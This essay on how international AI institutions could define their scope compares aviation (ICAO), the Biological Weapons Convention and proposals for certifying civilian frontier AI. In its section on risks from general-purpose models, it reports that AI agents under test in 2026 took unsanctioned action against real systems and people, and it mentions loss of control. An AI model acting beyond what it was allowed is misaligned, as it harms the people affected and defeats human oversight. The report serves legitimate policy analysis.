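# The scope of international AI institutions: mandates by domain and triggers by capability

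## What scope means, and why general-purpose AI makes it hard to set

An international institution is an arrangement that states, sometimes together with firms or other bodies, negotiate openly to require, forbid or permit certain conduct. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) count both the World Health Organization and diplomatic immunity, which has no bureaucracy, as institutions. An institution's scope is the set of activities, objects or risks over which it has authority. The scope of the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, covers civil aircraft. An institution's mandate is the set of tasks and powers that states give it within its scope.

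Nobody has settled what the scope of an international institution for artificial intelligence (AI) should be. The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies and lists the rules for updating their mandates as an open question. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, sketch an organisation that would set safety standards for the most capable models, and name "maintaining appropriate scope" as one of its key challenges. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, reports that in September 2026 leaders from more than 30 countries signed a call, led by Finland and Norway, that proposed exploring an institution that could convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

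### Scope among the other design choices

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal are political scientists who wanted to explain why states build their institutions so differently. They compare institutions on five dimensions:

- Membership is who belongs. The G7 admits a few rich countries, the United Nations almost every state.
- Scope is the range of issues that the institution covers.
- Centralization is the extent to which one body performs the common tasks. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, collects balance-of-payments statistics so that its members need not each gather their own.
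- Control is how members take decisions, above all by what voting rule. Permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions; no state has a veto in the General Assembly.
- Flexibility is how the rules cope with new circumstances, whether through an escape clause for a member in difficulty or through renegotiation of the whole agreement.

When people speak loosely of an institution's power, they mostly mean a mixture of centralization and control, which varies independently of scope. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade left out several important sectors, and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), broadened the scope by adding agriculture and services. The WTO's dispute system is only partly centralized, because a panel judges the dispute but the injured member has to retaliate itself. Admitting another country changes the membership but need not change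 scope or centralization.

States can also use scope as a bargaining tool. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states peaceful nuclear technology to make giving up nuclear weapons acceptable. Koremenos and colleagues expect states to link issues in this way when their interests differ widely or when they have strong incentives to cheat. They also explain that states limit these links because each added issue lengthens the bargaining, gives some government another chance to hold up the agreement until it gets what it wants, and creates a risk that failure on one issue will bring down the others.

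Sometimes states have little choice about the scope of an agreement because the issues are linked. In the Law of the Sea negotiations, states could not separate jurisdiction over ocean territory from fishing rights and the coastal environment, so they had to settle all three together. Much of the disagreement about the scope of AI institutions is about whether the issues raised by general-purpose AI are linked in the same way.

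### The parts of a scope rule

Lawyers split the scope of a regulation into what it regulates, whom, where and when. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls the "what" the material scope. This is the hard part to set for AI. A rule of material scope has four parts: the object it covers, the fact that triggers it, the duty that follows, and the procedure for changing any of these. The following sections examine each kind of rule by these four parts.

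The objects of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, are chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The trigger is a country's production or use of them, and the duty is to cut back. The procedure for change is amendment by the parties, which later proved important. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, recount that the protocol encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Nearly three decades passed before states agreed the Kigali Amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, and implementing it takes many more years.

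Whether the original list was too short depends on the treaty's purpose. Leaving out hydrofluorocarbons was right for a treaty about ozone, but it would have been a serious gap in a treaty about the atmosphere as a whole. Schuett's definitions of over-inclusive and under-inclusive rules also require knowing what a rule is for. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the regulation's objective, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that it should have covered.

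Schuett found that existing definitions of AI fail both tests. A definition based on a machine's ability to achieve goals covers a program that plays board games, which does not need regulation. Read strictly, it also excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goals. Schuett therefore advises lawmakers to drop the word AI from the scope rule and instead name the source of the risk, which may be a technical approach (how developers make the system), an application (what people use it for) or a capability (what it can do).

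None of these solves the problem. By Schuett's scoring, a rule based on applications can avoid over-inclusion but still misses risks, because two systems with the same use may differ greatly in danger. Rules based on capabilities are over-inclusive and also miss risks. For example, a vending machine and an industrial robot can both move physical objects, but no one would regulate them alike. Schuett proposes combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built by a particular method. A good definition must also be precise, understandable, easy to apply with the information at hand, and flexible enough to survive technical progress. These aims conflict with each other, and Schuett concedes that a broader description of a technical approach ages better but is less precise.

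He derived his tests from European and American law, and they also apply to treaties, with one difference. States might refuse to sign a treaty that covers too much, whereas an overly broad national statute still binds the people who dislike it.

### Wide participation against strict duties

The loss of signatures is half of what Cihon, Maas and Kemp call the dilemma of breadth and depth, in which an agreement usually has to trade some membership for more demanding rules, or the reverse. Their main example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Negotiators expected the United States Senate to reject a treaty with firm obligations, so they settled on a system in which states choose their own pledges and then review one another's progress. The American president could join such an agreement without the Senate's approval. Negotiators thus weakened every party's duties to bring in the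 United States, which later left.

The dilemma is most serious for a central body, because centralizing is meant to create an institution that is both powerful and comprehensive. Cihon and colleagues doubt that an AI body could be both. The states that lead in AI have the most to lose from strict rules, and they have resisted such rules before, on landmines and cyberwarfare. Several narrow agreements might work better, since a major power could join some and decline the rest.

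Central bodies are also slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. Once states have built a central body, they find it hard to change. This is the basis for the paper's best-known warning, that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Such an institution would discredit later, better attempts if it collapsed in public, or obstruct them if it survived without achieving anything.

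But fragmentation also causes problems, as Cihon and colleagues acknowledge. The hydrofluorocarbon episode is one of their examples of what happens when nobody has authority over neighbouring treaties. Poorer states and civil society groups cannot afford to attend every meeting of every body, and powerful states take an issue to whichever forum suits them, as rich countries did when they moved intellectual property into the trade regime. All of this evidence comes by analogy from trade, the environment and arms control, so it shows what can go wrong but not how likely that is with AI. Cihon and colleagues conclude only that a well-designed body with "a set of coherent issues" could be worth having.

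Cihon and colleagues consider the objection that AI is a collection of technologies too varied for one institution. They answer that energy and the environment are just as hard to define and yet have ministries. They suggest that a central body might cover a subset of linked issues, such as cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, or the computing hardware that AI runs on. That was a fair reply in 2020, but it is weaker now because of general-purpose models. An energy ministry can write separate rules for coal and nuclear power because a coal plant does not turn into a reactor, whereas a general-purpose model can move from one domain to another when a user types a different request.

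### What a general-purpose model is

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many different tasks and that other developers can build into many products. Developers make one by deep learning, which means running large amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units. They do not program each skill separately; a training procedure adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the outputs improve. To count as general-purpose under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, however its maker puts it on the market. The Act also distinguishes models from systems, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface.

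A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability that developers have reached so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms. Generality describes the range of tasks a model can perform, while "frontier" compares a model with its contemporaries. It is not always clear which models count as general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes models that predict the structures of biological molecules, because scientists can adapt them to many problems. A reader who thinks first of chatbots might leave these models out, but an institution concerned with pathogens would want them included.

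These models pose three kinds of risk. Misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, was the first to attract regulators. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In a competition during the same period, an AI agent, a system that acts with little human supervision, found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software.

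AI systems can also malfunction. The gravest malfunction is loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed that agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Unsanctioned action during tests is therefore no longer hypothetical, though it is much less serious than a permanent loss of control.

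The remaining harms come from the combined effect of many ordinary uses, without misuse or malfunction. They could arise if millions of people rely on AI for their thinking, or if employers hire fewer junior writers. Bengio and colleagues call these systemic risks. The AI Act uses the same phrase for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, so negotiators who use it may not notice that they mean different things.

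A single AI model can have uses that fall under different institutions. A school might use it to tutor pupils, which UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, could claim. A microbiology student might ask it about pathogens, as might somebody who hopes to release one, and these questions could fall under the Biological Weapons Convention. A security firm might use it to find and repair software flaws, and a thief could use it to find the same flaws. No single institution obviously covers software flaws, since separate bodies deal with technical standards, cybercrime and the conduct of war.

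If the body responsible for pathogens governs the whole model, its rules also apply to classroom uses, which is over-inclusion on a large scale. If each body instead governs only the use in its own field, all three could do their work properly without any of them examining the model those uses share. Schwab and colleagues point out that the model's capabilities arise when its developer trains it, and that every product built on it inherits them. No single application reveals all of these capabilities.

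National laws show how hard it is to set scope for general-purpose AI. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, from Kenya to the European Union. Four in five of the authorities they found had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and three-quarters of the binding instruments relevant to the technology did not define it. Prohibitions on what people do with a system outnumbered prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one, and most duties fell on those who deploy or buy AI rather than those who build the models. Where lawmakers did define a class of models, they used one or more of five methods to determine which systems were in scope: a written description, a number such as the amount of training computation, the setting of use, formal designation by an authority, or the type of content the system produces.

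### Which issues need international rules at all

An institution can make its scope easier to manage by leaving out whatever national governments can handle alone. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) offers four tests for deciding what to leave out.

Cross-border harm is the most familiar reason to govern AI internationally. If people in one country are harmed by what a developer in another releases, their government cannot protect them by regulating its own firms. Regulatory arbitrage is a second reason. Companies move, or threaten to move, to wherever the rules are laxest, which makes each government hesitate to be strict. A third is uneven capacity, since only a few states can test an advanced model. The fourth is interoperability, which means that national rules and technical standards fit together so that, for example, a regulator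 in one country can use an evaluation done in another.

Dennis and colleagues applied the tests to nine policy areas. They found strong benefits from international action in five: oversight of companies that supply computing power, labelling of content by origin, model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management procedures. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, chip distribution and bias reduction. The Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the study, concludes in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, that states should govern those four areas nationally or coordinate them less.

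These are estimates of what states would gain from cooperation, and a government may refuse to sign an agreement that would benefit it. Dennis and colleagues divided the field by data, computing power and models. None of their nine areas is a sector such as education or aviation, so their results cannot be used to judge whether a sectoral body would do the work better or worse than a new one. The results do help in deciding who should oversee the model that tutors, finds flaws and answers questions about pathogens. At least three of the four tests support international evaluation of whether it can help a novice make a weapon. The school's own government should probably decide how the same model marks an essay.

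## Mandates limited to one sector: civil aviation and civilian AI

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a United Nations agency with 193 member states. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, a treaty signed in December 1944, sets its scope. The published text, the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948), applies "only to civil aircraft". It excludes state aircraft, which include any aircraft in military, customs or police service.

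ICAO's field is broader than commercial aviation, though people often call it that. Article 5 gives aircraft on unscheduled flights the right to fly into or across another member's territory without prior permission. It gives those that fly for payment a further right to pick up and set down passengers and cargo, so the basic right must also cover unpaid flights. ICAO's scope includes a dentist flying her own plane to a conference abroad, but not an air force transport on the same route.

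### Sorting aircraft by use

The distinction between civil and state aircraft matters because a state aircraft may not enter another country's airspace without that country's authorization. The Convention does not explain when an aircraft is in military, customs or police service. From 1986, the international pilots' federation complained that governments applied Article 3 inconsistently. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994) traces how the rule became so vague.

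After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles denied Germany an air force, so the victors wanted a test to separate military aircraft from civil ones. Three expert committees, in Paris, Geneva and Washington, independently concluded that nobody could prevent the conversion of civil aviation to military use without also harming civil aviation. The Supreme War Council insisted on a test anyway, which led to the Nine Rules of 1922. These classified aircraft by engine size, speed, useful load and similar features. Many civil aircraft soon turned out to meet the military criteria, and governments abandoned the rules.

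The drafters at Chicago classified aircraft by use instead. The chairman of the committee that wrote Article 3 recalled in 1949 that its members knew the language was vague but thought it more practical than another attempt at a definition. An aircraft's status depends on whether it is being used in military, customs or police services at the time, so the same aircraft can be civil one day and a state aircraft the next. ICAO's secretariat listed eleven kinds of evidence for deciding, including the cargo, owner, crew, passengers and secrecy of the flight. Neither civil registration nor a cargo of munitions is decisive.

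States have disagreed about whether particular flights were civil. In October 1985 American aircraft forced an EgyptAir flight to land in Sicily because it was carrying suspects in the hijacking of the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The pilot considered it a civil charter. The United States argued that it was a state aircraft because its purpose was exclusively governmental, it had armed soldiers on board and the flight was secret. Four months later Israeli fighters forced down a Libyan airliner carrying Syrian officials, and Israel made a similar argument. Libya produced the aircraft's civil certificates, and ICAO's Council condemned Israel. ICAO's secretariat concluded from such cases that no formula would settle every case, but that use was still a better test than ownership, markings or technical features.

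### From standards to market access

ICAO's detailed rules are in annexes to the Convention. Article 37 lists their subjects, including airworthiness, crew licences and air traffic control, and adds any other matter concerning the safety, regularity and efficiency of air navigation. ICAO can therefore take up a new subject without a treaty amendment, so long as it concerns civil flying. It now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices across 19 annexes and six sets of procedures.

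A new standard typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption. The Council, made up of 36 states elected by the full membership, adopts it by a two-thirds vote, and it then takes effect unless a majority of all members register their disapproval. Under the usual calendar in ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Council adopts an amendment in March, states can object until about four months after the session, and the amendment applies from November. In more than seventy years, a majority had never objected.

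A government can depart from a standard if it notifies ICAO of the difference, which ICAO then reports to every other member. This softens the trade-off between wide membership and strict duties that Cihon, Maas and Kemp describe, since the Council can adopt a demanding standard without driving reluctant states out of the treaty. The standards would be easy to ignore if states had no other reason to comply. Article 33 provides one by obliging members to recognise one another's aircraft certificates and crew licences only where these meet ICAO's minimum standards. A state that falls below the minimum puts its airlines' access to foreign airspace at risk.

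ICAO audits governments to find out which states fall below its standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Auditors examine a state's aviation law and how well the state licenses and supervises its industry, and ICAO publishes the level of compliance. If the state seems unable to oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft properly, the auditors may record a "significant safety concern". ICAO does not punish anyone for this. The Convention's penalties, such as the loss of voting rights, are for those who default in a formal dispute.

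National regulators provide the pressure to comply. The best-known example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs its own assessments of foreign countries against ICAO standards. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that inspectors judge a country's ability to supervise its airlines and do not rate individual airlines. A well-run airline can therefore face restrictions because its government employs too few inspectors. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country that fails is rated Category 2. Its airlines that already fly to the United States may continue at current levels under closer surveillance, but may not expand. Those that do not yet fly there may not start unless they lease aircraft from a properly supervised carrier.

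An FAA downgrade can last for years. ICAO's auditors identified a significant safety concern in Thailand in 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country the same year because it had too few technical officers and problems with certification for hazardous goods. According to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025), Thailand resolved ICAO's concern in 2017 but did not regain the American rating until April 2025. For those eight years, the importing country's judgement counted for more than the international one. Mexico recovered faster. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) records the downgrade in May 2021, and *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) describes how American experts helped the Mexican authority fix the problems by September 2023.

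Few authorities were in Category 2 by then or soon after. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), which gives ratings as of April 2025, lists only Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and the joint authority of six Eastern Caribbean states in that category. Trager and colleagues also cite the fall in accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Those figures do not separate ICAO's contribution from that of better engines and radar. Trager and colleagues attribute much of the direct effect to national regulators, airlines and airports that work within ICAO's framework.

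### Thresholds inside the sector

ICAO's requirements within civil aviation depend partly on numerical thresholds. Annex 6 requires a collision-avoidance system on turbine-engined aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 5,700 kilograms or room for more than 19 passengers. CORSIA, ICAO's scheme for offsetting carbon dioxide from international flights, exempts operators whose emissions do not exceed 10,000 tonnes a year. ICAO's mandate covers gliders and airliners alike, and the thresholds determine how much it demands of each. Numerical limits failed when the Nine Rules used them to define the boundary of the sector itself.

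### Where the boundary failed and where it moved

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines jumbo jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The Chicago Convention regulated civil airliners in detail, but Article 3 required only that governments have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when writing rules for their military aircraft.

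In May 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, ICAO's members agreed to add Article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention. The article requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. It still protects only civil aircraft, but it now restricts what armed forces may do. It gives ICAO no say over how air forces build, maintain or crew their aircraft, so it extended the convention's scope only about as far as the disaster required.

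Even that amendment took more than fourteen years to come into force, while an annex can change in two. A treaty amendment needs a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and then ratification by at least two-thirds of the members, and it binds only those that ratify. By October 1993, nine years after the signing, 70 of the necessary 102 states had ratified Article 3 bis. It came into force on 1 October 1998 and now has 164 parties, according to ICAO's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*. Negotiators should therefore expect any sector boundary they write into a treaty to last for a generation.

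The Chicago Convention needed no amendment to cover drones, because its drafters had foreseen pilotless aircraft. Article 8 forbids flying one over another state without that state's special authorization. But the drafters could not foresee that millions of people would buy cheap drones and fly them close to home, with no airport or licensed pilot nearby. ICAO has concentrated its standards on larger remotely piloted aircraft that cross borders, and has left small drones mostly to national regulators. Many of these regulators set their own weight thresholds, commonly 250 grams for registration.

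Small drones have also brought back the problem that experts could not solve after 1918. A soldier can turn a civil aircraft into a military one in minutes by fixing a grenade to a shop-bought camera drone. The use test still classifies the drone correctly, but its only effect is to remove the drone from ICAO's scope when it becomes most dangerous.

### An ICAO for AI

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation model to AI. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would agree minimum standards with national regulators and then certify jurisdictions. To be certified, a country would have to put the standards into law and show that it could enforce them. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

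In a stronger version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified. This is meant to stop governments from leaving enforcement to each other, since punishing a violator takes political effort. If the ban is already law, a government has to make an effort to avoid enforcing it. Trager and colleagues concede that such an agreement would be harder to launch, and that it might start to unravel if one important market left.

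National regulators would inspect AI companies and license them, along with large data centres and models trained with more than a set amount of computation (the proposal gives 10²⁴ operations as an example). Certifying countries would also help protect technical secrets, a purpose it does not have in aviation. An inspector who examines a frontier model closely may learn how to build one, so governments with leading developers will not want foreigners to inspect those companies. If the home regulator does the inspecting, fewer secrets reach the international body. Countries without the staff to inspect could ask the IAIO to monitor firms for them.

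The proposal covers only civilian frontier models. Trager and colleagues define a frontier model as a model of broad use with capabilities sufficient to threaten public safety. This scope excludes a hospital's scheduling software, which is not a frontier model, and an intelligence agency's own advanced model, which is not civilian. The proposal combines a sector with a capability, much as ICAO combines civil aviation with take-off mass. The proposal's backers say the approach could later cover more than frontier models.

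Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, private companies were building most of the leading models. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the federal government about $3 billion. Second, regulating civilian AI looked feasible because all the leading AI states were already discussing it at home. Third, arms control is slow and often fails, and Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for it.

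The analogy with aviation is weakest for the trade bans. Officials can see which country an airliner comes from, but to enforce the import ban they would have to know which AI models had helped to design or run a product. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also acknowledge that the most powerful states' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation. A government may well hope to gain if a rival's AI industry slows down, whereas it has nothing to gain from a rival's plane crash.

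### The civilian limit in 2025 and 2026

The proposal defines civilian AI in two ways. One definition depends on the "application context", meaning what people use the technology for. The other counts all AI as civilian except what is "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the same work, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, also excludes systems based on who builds them. A commercial model that an army rents would therefore be military under the first definition but civilian under the second.

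Military use of commercial AI models is now ordinary. In July 2025 the United States Department of Defense awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 the department and Anthropic disagreed publicly over whether the company could forbid the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They argued over contract terms because no international rule covered the question. Private leadership in AI is the first reason for a civilian mandate, but it also weakens the boundary between civilian and military AI, because armies buy from private firms to get the best models.

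A government may also have some control over the release of a privately owned model. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public. By the spring of 2025, the authorities had registered more than 300 services. Such a licence does not make a model military, but a government that can delay a release or attach conditions to it already has some authority over the model, so "direct authority" is a matter of degree.

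The builder test also lets a government remove a private project from the IAIO's scope by taking it over for national security reasons, which is when other countries have most reason to worry. The weakness of a use test is that a developer could lose its exemption or its obligations whenever it signed a new customer. If the states that called in 2026 for a new international body limited it to civilian AI, they would have to choose between these tests.

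In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and limited its work to the non-military domain. The Assembly appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026. They assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, but do not regulate. The civilian limit hinders such a body less than it would hinder a regulator. If the panel finds that current models are good at discovering software flaws, that is also true of the copies that armies use. But the panel cannot examine how those models fail when a commander relies on them to choose targets.

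### Why the use test works for aircraft and not for model weights

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. A common criticism of such comparisons is that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. This criticism applies less to aviation because aircraft also have many uses. Article 3 has worked despite this since 1944 because an aircraft makes one flight at a time. Each flight has a crew, a cargo, an operator and usually a flight plan, which officials can examine to decide what the aircraft is doing.

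A model's weights are the numbers set by training, stored in a file. Thousands of copies can run at once, and a single copy can answer a pupil and an intelligence analyst at the same time, so the weights themselves are neither civil nor military. The content of a request does not settle whether a use is civil or military either, as Trager and colleagues note, because a security firm and a thief may ask for the same software flaws.

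AI also differs from aviation in timing. The risks that ICAO regulates arise mostly in flight, when an aircraft already has a use. A model acquires its capabilities in training, as Schwab and colleagues stressed, before it has any users. A regulator who wants to act during training cannot examine how the model is used, and can only ask who is building it and how capable it is likely to be.

Regulators can still distinguish military deployments from civilian ones. A contract with a defence ministry and a version on a classified network are similar to the evidence that ICAO's secretariat listed for classifying flights. A civilian body could therefore set rules for the training and release of every commercial model, whoever later buys it, without regulating military deployments. This version of the builder test is workable, though it would still miss models that governments train for themselves.

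### Civilian rules as a first step

Trager and colleagues call a civilian mandate a first step, in response to the objection that it omits the worst dangers. Military technology mostly rests on civilian technology and supply chains, so civilian rules would affect it indirectly. People could also come to expect armies to meet civilian safety standards, and inspectors would gain experience with monitoring methods that they could later adapt. *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) likewise lists groundwork for governing military AI among the proposal's advantages.

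The argument from shared technology is stronger now than it was in 2023. If a developer must meet a safety standard before it releases a model, an army that buys the same model benefits too. The benefit shrinks when the developer makes a special version, as Anthropic did in June 2025 for American national security agencies. Those models refuse less often when they handle classified material.

Aviation gives less reason to expect that a civilian institution will expand to cover military uses. Eight decades after the Chicago Convention was signed, Article 3 still excludes military aircraft, and Article 3 bis restricts armed forces only in how they treat civil aircraft. The proposal by Trager and colleagues does not depend on such an expansion. They want governments to pursue military agreements in parallel, and accept that these may look very different from the civilian regime. Two regimes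 would then apply to copies of the same model weights, and the military regime would have to start with whatever models the civilian regulator had allowed the developer to train.

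## Prohibitions defined by purpose: the biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Chicago Convention classifies an aircraft by its current use. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) similarly classifies a biological agent by what its holder keeps it for, so a state can break the treaty years before anyone uses a weapon. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It had 190 member states by the end of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) survey *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

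Article I of the *BTWC Text* (1972) forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons, equipment and delivery systems designed to spread such agents for hostile purposes. Lawyers call the test of peaceful justification the general purpose criterion, as the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) explains. The term is unrelated to general-purpose AI models.

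### The same flask, lawful and unlawful

A government laboratory may lawfully keep a flask of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping the same culture becomes unlawful if the army takes over the project and wants it for a weapon.

The type and quantity of the material held help to show its real purpose. A laboratory that could do its work with a harmless strain would have trouble explaining why it keeps a lethal one, and a vaccine project that needs a few flasks cannot justify a warehouse full.

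The rule therefore covers any biological agent or toxin, and the equipment for using it as a weapon. The trigger is the lack of a peaceful justification. The duty is total. Members may not keep even a small stock for deterrence, and Article II gave them nine months to destroy what they had or divert it to peaceful use.

Members can amend the rule, but an amendment binds only the states that accept it. They have preferred to interpret the text at review conferences, which they hold about every five years. For example, Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, because the negotiators did not want to duplicate the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which already banned use in war. Later review conferences declared that Article I also covers use.

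### What the open wording gained

The BWC covers only biological agents and toxins, but it covers them "whatever their origin or method of production". Its members therefore never had to amend it to include genetic engineering, which was in its infancy when the treaty opened for signature. The 1996 review conference confirmed that Article I extended to applications of genome studies. By contrast, the Montreal Protocol works from a list, so its parties had to amend it to add hydrofluorocarbons.

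The wording of Article I also applies to organisms designed with AI. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis 2026) reports that in August 2026 American researchers announced they had used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria such as *E. coli*. No list drawn up beforehand could have named these viruses, but Article I covered them as soon as they existed. It permitted them because the researchers wanted to fight bacterial disease.

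The breadth of the Biological Weapons Convention has led to disputes about what counts as a biological agent. Bijl, Cürük and Ding recount in *The INTENT Framework* that Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of spreading a crop-eating insect from an aircraft. In the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands maintained that the treaty did not cover insects.

### Why purpose is hard to inspect

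The larger problem with defining a prohibition by purpose is that inspectors cannot observe purpose directly. Breweries use equipment that can also produce biological weapons, and Lewis notes that early control efforts even considered restricting them. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, explains that the machines and methods used to make a medicine can also turn a pathogen into a weapon. An observer cannot immediately tell the two activities apart, and some specialists have concluded that true verification may be impossible.

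The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, the most serious known violator, had a veto.

The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents, but it expanded a secret weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and presented itself as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

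Although a list of forbidden agents would not have stopped a government that was prepared to lie, the purpose test made lying easier. Fermenters and cultures of dangerous bacteria were lawful in themselves, so the government only had to claim a peaceful purpose for them.

Inspectors with enough access can sometimes show that such a story is false. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors sweeping powers in Iraq. They discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme. The inspectors could infer the purpose from the quantity only because Iraq, after its defeat, had to open its records.

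In the 1990s BWC members tried to negotiate a milder version of these powers that everyone could accept. The draft protocol would have created an organisation whose inspectors regularly visited declared facilities and investigated suspicious ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, governments still disagreed in early 2001 about export controls and the scope of the visits. That July the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. These objections are connected, because to learn why a laboratory does its work, an inspector has to see the plans and records that governments and companies most want to keep private.

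Opinions differ on how much harm the gap has done. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva, credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Lewis offers another explanation, that such weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. If he is right, states have held back partly out of self-interest, and AI negotiators should not expect a ban without inspectors to work as well for a technology that is useful to its owner every day.

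### The American proposal for AI verification

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had ended the protocol talks in 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", and Fluegel urged diplomats to treat it as a political opening even though nobody expected AI to solve the problem alone.

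The US government published no plan. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that no fact sheet followed. American diplomats encouraged other countries to join the initiative, and on 15 December 2025 they held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised AI's potential to strengthen implementation, verification and enforcement.

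At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He returned to verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the system to that month's negotiations. When talks resumed in August 2026, the only working paper was Iran's, about attacks on medical and biological facilities, and American delegates were questioning the phrase "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification.

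AI could still help with verification. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests that software could compare members' reports with scientific papers, budgets and purchasing records, then pass anomalies to human analysts. For instance, analysts might ask about a sudden fall in publications from a busy laboratory.

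However, the available data are limited. In the year that the review examined, 113 members filed the voluntary reports, and 74 of them kept theirs restricted. A system that relied on public reports would have covered only about a fifth of the membership, and would have directed most of its questions at the states that disclosed most. It would also have faced the long-standing difficulty that a pattern of purchases that fits a weapons programme may equally fit a vaccine factory.

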